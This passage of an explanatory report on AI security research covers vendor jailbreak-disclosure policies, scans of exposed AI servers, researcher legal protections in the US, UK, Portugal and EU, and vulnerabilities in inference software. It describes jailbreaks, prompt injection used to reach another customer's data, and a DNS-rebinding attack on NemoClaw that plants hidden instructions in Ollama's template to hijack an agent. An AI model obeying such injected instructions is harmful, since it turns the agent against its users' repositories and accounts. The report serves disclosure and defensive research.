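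| Developer | Are jailbreaks in scope? | Where can a researcher report one? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty program, after OpenAI accepts the researcher and she signs a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Yes, for the same weapons and for cyberattacks | A similar closed program for weapons, and an open, unpaid one for cyberattacks |
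| Google | No | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product |
| Meta | No, nor are other problems with a model's content | No dedicated route |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | No, nor are other model issues | A general safety email address |

A company can welcome AI reports in general and still reject reports of jailbreaks, as Google and Meta do. Piao and colleagues list both among the nine most supportive vendors, but the two companies' programs concentrate on familiar security problems, such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts.

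In the policy that Piao and colleagues examined, Google justified excluding jailbreaks by arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may not be feasible to mitigate completely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Google's further argument that a fix "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which is why Google prefers reports through the product itself.

They reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but she gets no acknowledgment and cannot track the report. She also cannot describe how she got the response, which Google's engineers would need to know to prevent similar ones.

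Google's point about the user's own session is a good argument when somebody tricks a chatbot into swearing, but a poor one when the answer would help somebody build a weapon, because that puts people outside the session at risk. The disagreement about repair is partly about different things. Google may well be right that nobody can eliminate jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave may be right that a developer can block a particular one soon after learning of it. Software companies accept reports of memory errors even though they can't eliminate those either. The difficulty of a complete fix is a better argument against paying for every variation of a jailbreak than against providing a way to report serious ones.

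An address for reports doesn't guarantee a response, so a policy should also commit the vendor to respond. In October 2025, for example, Barton-Cooper wrote to SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience with one company.

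Anthropic's open program covers cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, one of its models. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may report the same jailbreak to other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer that Anthropic opened the program because of outside pressure. The US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 within days of its launch, after an alleged cyber jailbreak. Their inference would explain why the program for weapons stayed closed. Even under the open program, a researcher who gets the model to write attack code may not test it on a stranger's server.

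### The British principles

In September 2025, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute published a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, which examines how far vulnerability disclosure tools could help with "safeguard bypasses", a term that includes jailbreaks. According to Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, the post distinguishes bounty programs for bypasses from disclosure programs for them, and draws on the institute's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents.

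Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main principles for programs that invite the public to report ways around AI safeguards. A program should define its scope clearly so that participants know what counts as success. The developer should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting the public. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique identifier for each one and tools for copying and sharing the attack.

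A goal such as "make the model say something dangerous" would lead to a long argument about what counts as dangerous. A developer could instead set ten forbidden questions and require the researcher to get usable answers to all ten, so that she knows what to aim for and when to stop.

The two agencies warned that a program can create a lot of work sorting and managing reports, and that opening one does not by itself make a model safer. According to Rowe, they advise developers to have mature security and disclosure processes first, because developers without them may mishandle the bypasses they receive. The questions the agencies left open include how to judge the severity of a bypass without knowing where the model will be used, what to do about attacks that work on several developers' models, and how public a program should be. The principles are addressed to developers, but researchers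 can also use them to decide whether a program is worth joining.

### Systems that belong to strangers

Security companies also study AI systems whose owners have not given permission and may not know that anyone is looking. They scan the internet for servers that anyone can reach, and several companies published counts of these servers in 2026.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses where software accepts requests, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a basic form of login. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Lava found that number of exposed interfaces for remotely controlling a server's power and firmware. The two totals measure different things and are close by coincidence. Many of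 the servers Lava found belonged to ordinary businesses and cloud companies, not AI data centers.

An "exposed" server is one that a stranger can reach, though it may still require a password. The security company Intruder counted both exposed servers and those that required no authentication (Marr, an Intruder engineer, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*). Of more than 5,200 exposed Ollama servers, 1,652 answered requests without authentication. For Open WebUI, a chat interface, only 24 of more than 12,000 did, or about 0.2%. Reporting only the number of exposed servers would make the two products look about equally insecure, or Open WebUI worse.

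Intruder also found its targets by searching public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption. It looked for addresses beginning with "ai" or "llm" and for the names of popular AI products, so it missed servers with other names. Like the other companies that publish these counts, Intruder sells security products and benefits from alarming numbers. That is a reason to check what each number measures, though not to dismiss the numbers.

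There is no sharp line between observing a stranger's server and intruding on it. The scanning company Censys was clearly observing when it looked for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that connects models to tools and data and does not require authentication. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports 12,520 reachable services on April 28, 2026. Censys asked each service for the list of tools it offers any visitor, but never ran any of them. About 90 servers listed tools for running commands on the machine.

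Because of this restraint, Censys could not tell whether those tools worked. One server seemed to offer a company's production settings and access keys, and Censys concluded that it was most likely a honeypot, a decoy set up to attract attackers. Trying the keys might have settled the question, but it could also have meant using a stranger's credentials. A researcher in this position should write only that a server "advertises" a tool.

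Intruder went a little further and sent the word "Hello" to each Ollama server that listed a model, to see whether the server would ask for a login. This made strangers' computers do a small amount of work, and some of the servers passed requests on to commercial models that somebody was paying for. Only 31% of the servers answered, so a count of every server that listed a model would have been about three times too high. Sending one harmless word to each server seems justified, because Intruder could not have learned this just by looking. Some replies suggested that a server handled medical data, and Marr writes that the team "couldn't morally explore any further".

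Other parts of Intruder's report are harder to defend. Marr describes private conversations that his team found in open chatbots, and quotes a few words from one. A researcher can show that a chatbot exposes its users' history by establishing that the page opens without a login, and doesn't need to know what the users were talking about.

The security company Wiz scanned 3,074 installations of LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to many model providers and can hold the access key for each. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that 294 of them accepted the software's default administrator key. Of these, 191 required no authentication. The other 103 required a key, but the default one is in the documentation. Trying that key on a stranger's gateway goes beyond observing, even if the tester disconnects at once, and in some countries it may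 be a crime. The finding is valuable because an attacker would try the same key, but an independent researcher shouldn't assume that she may repeat the test just because a well-known company has done it.

Changing anything on a stranger's system is intrusion by any standard, and it is seldom necessary. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* explains that a visitor to an open Ollama server can delete its models, fill its disk or create new models with their own instructions. A researcher can confirm all of this on her own copy of Ollama, which is free. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that Lava found a flaw in an Nvidia program for monitoring graphics processors that let an attacker crash the program without logging in, and that more than 2,000 servers at about 300 organizations exposed it. Here too, a researcher can count the exposed servers without crashing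 any, and test the crash on her own machine.

A scan leaves the researcher with a long list of owners to warn, many of whom publish no security contact. Intruder told the businesses and users it could reach. A researcher may do more good by telling the software's developers. Lava reported the flaw it found to Nvidia, which released a fix for everyone. Marr's team read the source code of several exposed products and found that a fresh installation did not require a password unless the owner turned that feature on. If the developers change that default, future owners will be safer without a warning from a researcher.

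## What legal protection does a researcher have?

A researcher who means well can still break the law, because computer-misuse laws prohibit unauthorized access mostly regardless of motive. These laws are her most serious legal risk, since breaking them can leave her with a criminal record. Copyright law may also forbid her to break a digital lock, even on a product she owns. A company's terms of service may prohibit her tests too, though a company that catches her violating them will usually only close her account.

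### Authorization in the United States

The main federal law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed "authorized access", and thereby obtain information. A person exceeds authorized access when she uses legitimate access to get information she has no right to get. Victims can also sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year.

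Courts disagreed for years about whether breaking a rule on how to use a system counted as exceeding authorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because he had a right to get that information, whatever his reason. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a particular area within it.

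In a footnote, the Court left open whether contracts and policies count as gates, or only technical barriers. If a contract can be a gate, an AI company could make sending a forbidden prompt a possible crime by adding a sentence to its terms. If only technical barriers count, a customer who sends the same prompt has probably only broken a contract.

The CFAA separately punishes people who intentionally damage a computer, which includes making it unavailable. A researcher who deliberately crashes someone else's inference server could therefore commit a crime even if anyone was free to connect to it.

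In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Under the department's definition, a researcher must access the computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use what she learns primarily to make that kind of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a vulnerability and demands money to keep quiet about it does not meet this definition. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, uses the same definition.

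The Justice Department's policy binds only federal prosecutors. A state can still charge a researcher under its own computer crime law, and a company can still sue her. She also can't enforce the policy in court, and the department could change it without approval from Congress.

The policy is about security flaws, so it may not cover all AI research either. Getting a hiring model to reveal another applicant's file is plainly security research, but testing whether the model marks down older applicants may not be. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, makes this point in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI.

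### The 2024 copyright decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption on a program. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption for good-faith security research lets a researcher bypass such measures on software in a device she has lawfully acquired.

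In the proceeding that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for a new exemption for research into bias and other untrustworthy behavior in generative AI. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee had urged the Copyright Office to extend the security exemption to AI safety. The Register advised against the new exemption, and the Librarian did not grant it. The Register agreed that the research was important, but found that companies' control of their online platforms caused the researchers' difficulties, which an exemption from section 1201 would not solve.

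The petitioners lost, but the reasoning is mildly reassuring. A researcher who types prompts into a chatbot seems to have less to fear from copyright law than from the company, which can close her account. Still, the decision did not rule out that a jailbreak could count as circumvention. The legal risk is less certain for a researcher who decrypts a protected model file or defeats a license check, because encryption and license checks look much more like the locks that Congress had in mind.

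### What a safe harbor can promise

A safe harbor is a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its conditions. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two kinds for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from lawsuits if they followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts.

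The second kind matters because a researcher testing a model's safeguards sends the same prompts as someone trying to misuse it. Abuse-detection software may well block both, and the researcher then loses access in the middle of her tests, without a lawsuit or a chance to explain. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, or could give reasons for suspensions and hear appeals.

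On January 20, 2026, HackerOne launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which companies on its platform can adopt. HackerOne lists a later paper led by Longpre among the recommendations it followed. The announcement describes the main commitments (HackerOne, 2026), and HackerOne's documentation adds rules about how they apply.

| Provision | What it means for the researcher |
|---|---|
| Authorization | The company recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized. This covers tests of model behavior, unintended outputs, ways around safeguards and robustness. |
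| No legal action | The company will not take her to court over that research. |
| Terms of service | The company grants limited exemptions from terms that would otherwise forbid the research. |
| Claims by others | If a third party pursues her over authorized research, the company will support her. |
| Ownership | The promises cover only AI systems that the company owns or controls. |
| Scope | The list of systems she may test stays the same. |
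| Timing | Protection should apply from the start of the research, and the company may not withdraw it retroactively. |
| Disputes | The company should not decide alone whether she acted in good faith. If they disagree, both should look to established practice. |

The authorization is the most valuable part because it addresses the central question in computer-misuse law. If the owner has already agreed to the access, it is hard to call it unauthorized. The rule on timing also helps, because without it a company could read an embarrassing report and then decide that its author had never qualified for protection.

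A company can waive only its own rights. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or stop its customers from suing a researcher who has read their messages. If the company's assistant runs on another developer's model, the company can't waive that developer's terms either. A company's promise to support the researcher helps with such claims but doesn't prevent them. A researcher planning risky work should ask what the support includes, since it may be only a letter confirming that she had permission and not cover her legal fees.

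HackerOne's framework follows the legal half of the 2024 proposal more closely than the technical half. The announcement mentions limited exemptions from terms of service, but no procedure for restoring a closed account. A company that uses HackerOne may not have adopted the AI safe harbor. New programs get the older safe harbor for conventional software by default, but companies have to turn on the AI version. A badge on the program's page shows which safe harbors the company has adopted.

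A safe harbor also comes with conditions. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as quoted by CyberScoop, limits researchers to actions "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a potential vulnerability exists, and expects them not to take or delete data. A researcher who proves a leak with one record and then downloads ten thousand more has probably lost the protection.

### Britain's unfinished reform

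British law gives researchers less protection. Raywood's *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* explains that a person commits the basic offense under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 by making a computer do something to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. Prosecutors don't have to prove damage or a bad motive. In 2005, a court convicted the security consultant Daniel Cuthbert under the act for quickly testing a charity's donation website that he said he had feared was fraudulent.

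Prosecutions of researchers seem to be rare, but researchers can suffer without being prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* reports that police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after somebody wrongly linked his research to WannaCry, a destructive attack in 2017. By contrast, The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who admitted to a senior police officer having accessed a criminal's network. The officer said there was no need to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest, but an insurer is unlikely to accept that as a guarantee.

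On December 3, 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis announced that the government was considering a "statutory defence", a protection written into law that a defendant could rely on in court. *Latest News*, published by CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change, records the announcement and the slow progress since. In February 2026, members of Parliament proposed adding two clauses to a separate cybersecurity bill. One of them, debated in TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026), would have required the government to review the need for a defense within 12 months of the bill becoming law. According to CyberUp Campaign, the sponsors withdrew both clauses after ministers assured them that reform was coming.

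The government then included the reform in a planned National Security Bill, part of the program for the new session of Parliament that the King announced in May 2026. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* noted that the briefing documents did not settle whether the bill would contain a defense for researchers.

A week later, The Record reported details of the plan from several people briefed on it, whom it did not name. The defense would protect a researcher only if:

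- the charge concerned scanning systems that face the internet;
- she stopped the moment she identified a vulnerability;
- she did the test herself and did not direct anyone else to do it;
- she was a British national with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council.

About 300 people held that accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the British cybersecurity industry. The percentage is a rough guide, since many of the 70,000 never look for vulnerabilities and many people who do are students or hobbyists outside the industry. Still, a defense for 300 people seems unlikely to protect most researchers.

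The limits on what a researcher may do are arguably a bigger problem than the limits on who qualifies. If she has to stop as soon as she suspects a vulnerability, she can't confirm that it is real, and system owners often won't act without proof. Companies based abroad, such as Censys, already scan British systems continuously. The rule against directing others would also make it hard to supervise junior staff or use automated tools. The plan did not address whether an AI agent's tests would count as the researcher's own.

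The government reportedly fears that a broad defense would give criminals an excuse. To address this, CyberUp proposes a defense that depends on whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the researcher took reasonable steps to reduce the risk, what she intended, and whether she was competent, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026). A court would find these questions harder to answer than whether someone holds a certificate, but they are about what the researcher did, and an accredited person can also be careless. Jen Ellis, a policy adviser to the government, told The Record that a test based on credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

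The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be broader. There is no bill yet. In late November 2026, *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reported that the government expected to bring forward the National Security Bill the following year. The National Security (State Threats) Bill of summer 2026, discussed in Index on Censorship's *The UK government rushing through terror laws will stifle journalism* (2026), is a different bill about groups backed by foreign states. For now, British researchers work under the 1990 act with no statutory defense for their research.

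### Portugal's defense for good-faith research

Portugal changed its cybercrime law in 2025 through Decree-Law 125/2025. Computer Weekly summarizes the main conditions. Someone who accesses a system without explicit permission will not face punishment if she acts only to find vulnerabilities and reports them immediately. She must avoid harmful methods, such as installing malware or flooding a service with traffic. She must also respect the integrity of any data she finds and delete it within 10 days after the owner has dealt with the problem. She must not seek economic gain beyond ordinary professional pay.

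These conditions concern what a researcher does, so a student could meet them as easily as a certified consultant. They also leave room for a researcher to confirm what she has found, which the British plan would not. However, the immunity only covers punishment under Portuguese law, so a researcher who works in Lisbon and tests a server in London may still have to consider the Computer Misuse Act.

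CyberUp also lists Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta and the United States among the places that protect cybersecurity professionals. The protections on its list take different legal forms. The American protection against criminal charges is largely a policy for prosecutors, while the Portuguese one is a law.

### What the EU asks of manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on companies that sell hardware and software, but it gives researchers no immunity. Under the regulation's timetable, the duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in products and severe security incidents has applied to manufacturers since September 11, 2026. Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027.

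A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning to the designated national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the vulnerability, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or another remedy is available. For a severe incident, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

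A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on her own machine doesn't start the manufacturer's deadline. If she finds signs that somebody else is already using the vulnerability, she should put that at the top of her report, because the manufacturer may have only a day to act on it.

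From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and an address for vulnerability reports. That should help with companies that have no reporting channel, like the 96 that Piao and colleagues counted, but it won't cover every AI vendor. The regulation applies to products, including the remote services they need to function, and generally excludes services offered purely online. It also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A company that sells an inference server in the EU would have these duties, but the provider of a chatbot that people use only through a website probably would not.

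### Three cases

A researcher is legally safest working on her own computer. If she downloads a model with open weights and tries to jailbreak it there, she is the one who authorizes the access, so computer-misuse law largely doesn't apply. Copyright law matters only if she has to bypass a technical lock, and openly published weights normally have none. The model's license may restrict some uses, so she should read it. Some outputs are illegal even on her own machine. In many countries it is a crime to create sexual images of children, and intending to test safeguards may not be a defense. She also needs to know where her tools connect, because an agent running on her computer can still break into someone else's server.

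A researcher's legal risk in testing a hosted model depends heavily on what she gets it to do. Suppose she has a paid account and persuades the model to answer a question that it should refuse. The company allowed her to send prompts, so after *Van Buren* a CFAA claim looks weak, unless a court decides that the terms of service limit her authorization. She could still easily lose her account. If she instead uses prompt injection to retrieve another customer's invoice, she has reached an area of the system that the company meant to be off limits to her, and the claim becomes much stronger. A safe harbor could help her a great deal in that case, provided that it covers AI research and the invoice belongs to a test account. She should arrange to save her records outside the service before she starts, since she may lose access to her evidence if the company closes her account.

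A stranger's exposed server is the hardest case because the owner has promised the researcher nothing. In the United States, a researcher could cite *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which a federal appeals court held in 2022 that a company collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably had not accessed them "without authorization". The ruling was preliminary and concerned web pages meant for the public. It offers some support to Intruder, which sent "Hello" to open Ollama servers, although running a model uses more computing power than showing a page. It would be much less help to someone who repeated Wiz's test of the default LiteLLM key, because a login restricts access even when the key is in the manual.

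In Britain, a researcher who knows that a server's owner never agreed to her access is at legal risk even if the server has no password. Even the planned defense might not cover sending the "Hello", because she would have to stop once she had identified a vulnerability, before confirming that the server answered.

Portugal's law looks more generous, but it would require the researcher to report each vulnerability immediately. That would be a lot of work, because a scan can find hundreds of servers whose owners publish no contact address.

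## How are flaws found in the software and hardware that run models?

Much of the software that runs models is free to download, so a researcher can look for vulnerabilities in it on her own machine. This avoids most of the legal trouble of testing someone else's server, and she has a good chance of finding something.

People routinely download models from strangers. The server that runs a model has to parse its file, reading the header and tables and laying out the contents in memory. Parsing code is complicated, and programmers can easily leave out a necessary check on a number in the file.

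Many servers also ship without a login. @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026) explains that Ollama's designers meant it to run on a user's own computer and gave it no authentication, but people often open it to a network so that other programs and users can reach it. One process then handles everyone's requests and may hold access keys for other services, so a single memory error can expose all of this data. Developers of competing servers also copy each other's code, so a mistake in one product may appear in several others.

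### Reading the code that loads a model

A researcher reading parsing code looks for numbers that come from the file and traces each one to where the program uses it. If the program never checks the number against something it can measure independently, such as the file's actual length, she may have found a vulnerability.

CVE-2026-7482 is a memory leak in Ollama, which loads models from GGUF files. These files store a model's weights in tables called tensors and declare each tensor's position and size. As The Hacker News explains, Ollama did not check that the declared position and size fitted inside the file, so a file could declare a tensor far larger than the data it contained. When Ollama quantized such a model, converting it to a more compact number format, it read past the end of the memory set aside for the data and wrote whatever was there into the new model file.

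That memory could contain access keys, other users' conversations, or system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. The leak could be worse if programmers had connected Ollama to a coding agent, because the output of the agent's tools also passed through that memory. The server did not crash or report an error, as @IT points out, so its owner had no obvious reason to investigate.

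Ollama's developers wrote it in Go, a language that normally stops a program from reading outside its own tables. The vulnerable function used Go's "unsafe" package, which lets a programmer bypass that protection. Researchers can search a large project for every use of this package and read those parts first.

Ollama fixed the leak in version 0.17.1. According to MITRE's official catalog record, *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), before reading a tensor, Ollama now checks that its declared offset plus its size does not exceed the size of the file. If a 1,000-byte file declares a 900-byte tensor starting at byte 600, the sum is 1,500 and Ollama rejects the file. The developers also added a length check just before the unsafe read.

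Ollama's developers fixed the flaw fairly quickly, but few people could tell that the fix mattered. GCVE's copy of the record (2026) gives February 25, 2026 as the date the vulnerability became public. *Bleeding Llama* (2026), the advisory from Cyera, the security company that found the flaw, came out on May 5. @IT reports that Ollama did not present the new version as a security update. Cyera asked MITRE for a CVE identifier after the release, but the request was pending for months. Without an identifier, the scanners that many companies rely on could not flag the problem. Cyera then turned to Echo, another company authorized to assign identifiers, which checked the fix independently and published a full record.

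Cyera estimated that about 300,000 Ollama servers were reachable from the internet, many more than Intruder found with its narrower search. Some of their owners probably put off an update that looked routine. A researcher in Cyera's position might do better to request the vulnerability identifier while the maintainers are still writing the patch.

Reading code can also show that two versions of a program protect their users differently. The security company Striga found that Ollama's updater checked an update's signature on macOS but not on Windows. A signature is cryptographic proof of who made the update. A second flaw let the Windows updater write files outside its own folder. Together, the flaws could let someone who controlled the source of the updates run a program every time the user logged in.

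The Hacker News reports that Striga published its findings after 90 days without a patch, and that users could protect themselves in the meantime by turning off automatic updates. CERT Polska, the Polish response team which had taken over coordination, listed versions up to 0.17.5 as vulnerable, but Striga's co-founder said the problem extended to 0.22.0. A user running version 0.20 could have concluded from CERT Polska's list that they were safe when, according to Striga, they were not, so researchers have good reason to retest the latest version just before publishing.

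### Fuzzing with overlapping requests

Reading code is less effective for finding bugs that depend on timing, because each part can look correct on its own. Researchers can look for these bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzers send malformed data, one input at a time. GRIEF, the University of Maryland tool behind Zhao and colleagues' findings, instead sends valid requests and varies when they arrive, overlap and stop.

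An inference server keeps intermediate results in a store called the KV cache and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same words. When memory runs short, the server discards some of these results and gives the space to another request. If its record of which results are stored where is out of date, one request may read another's results. A test that sends a single request and waits for the reply does not trigger this flaw.

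GRIEF works with traces, which are timetables for sending requests, cancelling them and disconnecting. It runs each trace against the server, measures things like response times and memory use, and keeps the traces that put the server under unusual pressure. It then alters those traces by shifting the times, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces.

Anyone can recognize a crash, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a model may answer the same question in several ways. GRIEF therefore reruns a suspicious trace with random choice turned off and finds the first word that differs from the original output. (Strictly, it compares tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model produces.) Then it calculates

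Δ = log P(new word) − log P(old word)

where P is the probability that the model gave each word in the rerun. If the old word is still among the likeliest candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near-tie. Suppose the new word had a probability of 41% and the old one 40%. Δ is then about 0.02, and a rounding error could have tipped the choice. If the probabilities were 90% and 0.1%, Δ would be about 6.8, and the server probably did something different the first time.

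By July 2026, when Brachfeld (2026) described the project for the university, GRIEF had found 16 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang. The developers had confirmed 10 of them, and four had CVE identifiers. The May version of the paper reported 15 findings and two identifiers, and its breakdown by type covers 13 of the findings:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed by developers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
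| Corrupted state or broken isolation | 7 | 7 | One request changes the answer to another |
| Slowdown | 4 | 2 | One user's requests stall everyone else's |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | The server process stops |

To see how the corruption affects users, the researchers sent school arithmetic problems with known answers to a server. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times alongside an ordinary request, and ten times alongside a request that triggered the flaw. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model consistently answered 87 when the problem ran alone and 63 when it ran with the triggering request. It had left the first 24 out of the sum, but its explanation was as fluent as before.

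Most people who saw that answer would blame the model, and Brachfeld reports that users often mistake such failures for hallucinations. The trials with an ordinary request alongside are important because the answers stayed stable, which let the researchers rule out both the model's arithmetic and the mere presence of a second user as causes.

The person sending the triggering request has little control over the result. When the researchers replaced the request's text with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. This makes the flaw different from prompt injection and suggests that the attacker's words were not leaking into the victim's answer. Brachfeld writes that in some cases one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session, which would be more serious. The May paper claims less, since its attacker cannot choose a victim or dictate an answer, and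 it does not demonstrate targeted data theft.

The slowdown is easier to measure. Eight ordinary clients of a vLLM server normally waited a median of about 12 milliseconds for the first word of a reply, measured over 3,618 requests. Then another client began sending a particular kind of valid request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the ordinary clients' requests got a first word, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Service returned to normal when the extra client stopped.

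The researchers traced this to the loop that drives the whole server. The operating system kept pausing that loop, and the GPU sat idle during each pause. A fairer queue would not have helped, because the code that manages the queue was paused too.

GRIEF found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes. The server accepted each kind of request separately, but the combination left it with an outdated record of which adapters (small add-ons that specialize a model) it had loaded, and the process shut down. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs looked normal until then. Developers would struggle to reproduce this from a written description, but they can replay a saved trace.

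Fuzzing cannot show that a server has no vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues tested two servers, mostly with a very small model on one GPU, and large installations may fail in other ways. How much a finding matters also depends on who shares the server, since a stall that would be an attack on a public service may only annoy five colleagues.

### Searching for copies of a known bug

A researcher who understands one vulnerability can search other projects for the same mistake. The security company Oligo did this with a flaw it found in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building on its Llama models. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowMQ* explains that the framework received messages through ZeroMQ, a library for sending data between programs, using a function that automatically unpacked each message with pickle. Pickle is as dangerous in a message as in a model file. If the connection was open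 to a network and required no authentication, anyone who could reach it could run code on the server.

Meta stopped using pickle for these messages and switched to JSON, a text format that describes data and does not run code. But Oligo soon found the same or nearly the same code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and Modular Max. The Hacker News (2025) also lists Microsoft among the affected companies. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* reports that the way the bug had spread surprised the researchers more than the bug itself. Developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line.

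Copied code is harder to track than a shared library, because it doesn't appear in a program's list of dependencies and there may be no record of where it came from. The public vulnerability catalog lists the flaw Meta fixed as CVE-2024-50050, but a vLLM developer who read that entry would have seen it described as a problem in someone else's product.

Researchers can easily search public code for an unsafe function's name, but a match doesn't prove that a program is vulnerable. They still have to find out who can connect to that part of the program and whether an attacker's message would reach the function. A program that uses the function only to pass messages within one isolated machine may pose little danger. The search will also miss code where developers made the same mistake without using that function name.

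Ideally, she should do this before the first vendor publishes its fix, because after that anyone can read the fix and run the same search.

### Testing where two products meet

Two products can each work as designed and still be unsafe together. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) describes a case that Oasis Security found in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's tool for running the AI agent OpenClaw. NVIDIA released it in March 2026 as a safer way to run such agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*. NemoClaw confines the agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and programs the agent can access. The model can run outside the sandbox, in Ollama.

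Ollama has no login, so it relies on two checks to keep hostile web pages out. The first is on which website a request comes from. The second is on the name the browser used to address the server, and it rejects names that do not belong to the local machine. Ollama skips the second check when its owner sets it to accept connections from other machines. NemoClaw used that setting because the agent in its sandbox could not otherwise reach the model.

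With the second check turned off, a malicious web page could use DNS rebinding, an old technique that tricks a browser into treating a server on the user's own computer as part of the attacker's website. The remaining check accepted the page's requests because they seemed to come from the same site. One visit to the page was enough to give an attacker control of the model server.

The researchers then showed how an attacker could use that control against the agent. Ollama uses a template to turn a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker could change the template to add a hidden instruction to every later conversation, even though the agent supplied its own system prompt. The sandbox still protected the files on the computer, but the agent could misuse any code repository or company account it was allowed to use.

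To look for flaws like this, a researcher can list the assumptions built into each product about the other and check them against the real settings. Ollama's designers seem to have assumed that an owner who opened it to a network would protect it some other way, but NemoClaw provided no such protection. The researcher should not rely on what the installer displays. NemoClaw's installer displayed a message that Ollama was on "localhost", meaning the user's own machine, when it was listening on every network the machine was connected to.

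Oasis reported its findings to NVIDIA, which patched the flaw. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* says that NVIDIA classifies the flaw as missing authentication, and that its severity rating assumes an attacker on a neighboring network who needs no help from the user. That fits someone in the same office who connects directly to the open server. It fits the web page attack poorly, because that attack could come from anywhere and requires the user to visit the page. When a flaw can be exploited in two ways, a report should describe both.

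Researchers also have reason to tell Ollama's developers about a finding like this. Any other product that changes the same setting will switch off the same check, and a patch to NemoClaw won't prevent that.

### Tampering with the hardware

A running model's weights are in the machine's memory, so someone who can alter that memory can change the model's behavior without touching the model file or the server software. On October 29, 2026, CNN reported that the security company Eclypsium had done this on an NVIDIA platform. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes one test in which the researchers greatly raised the probability that a model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay home instead of going to the hospital. The attack took less than a minute,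 and nothing alerted the user.

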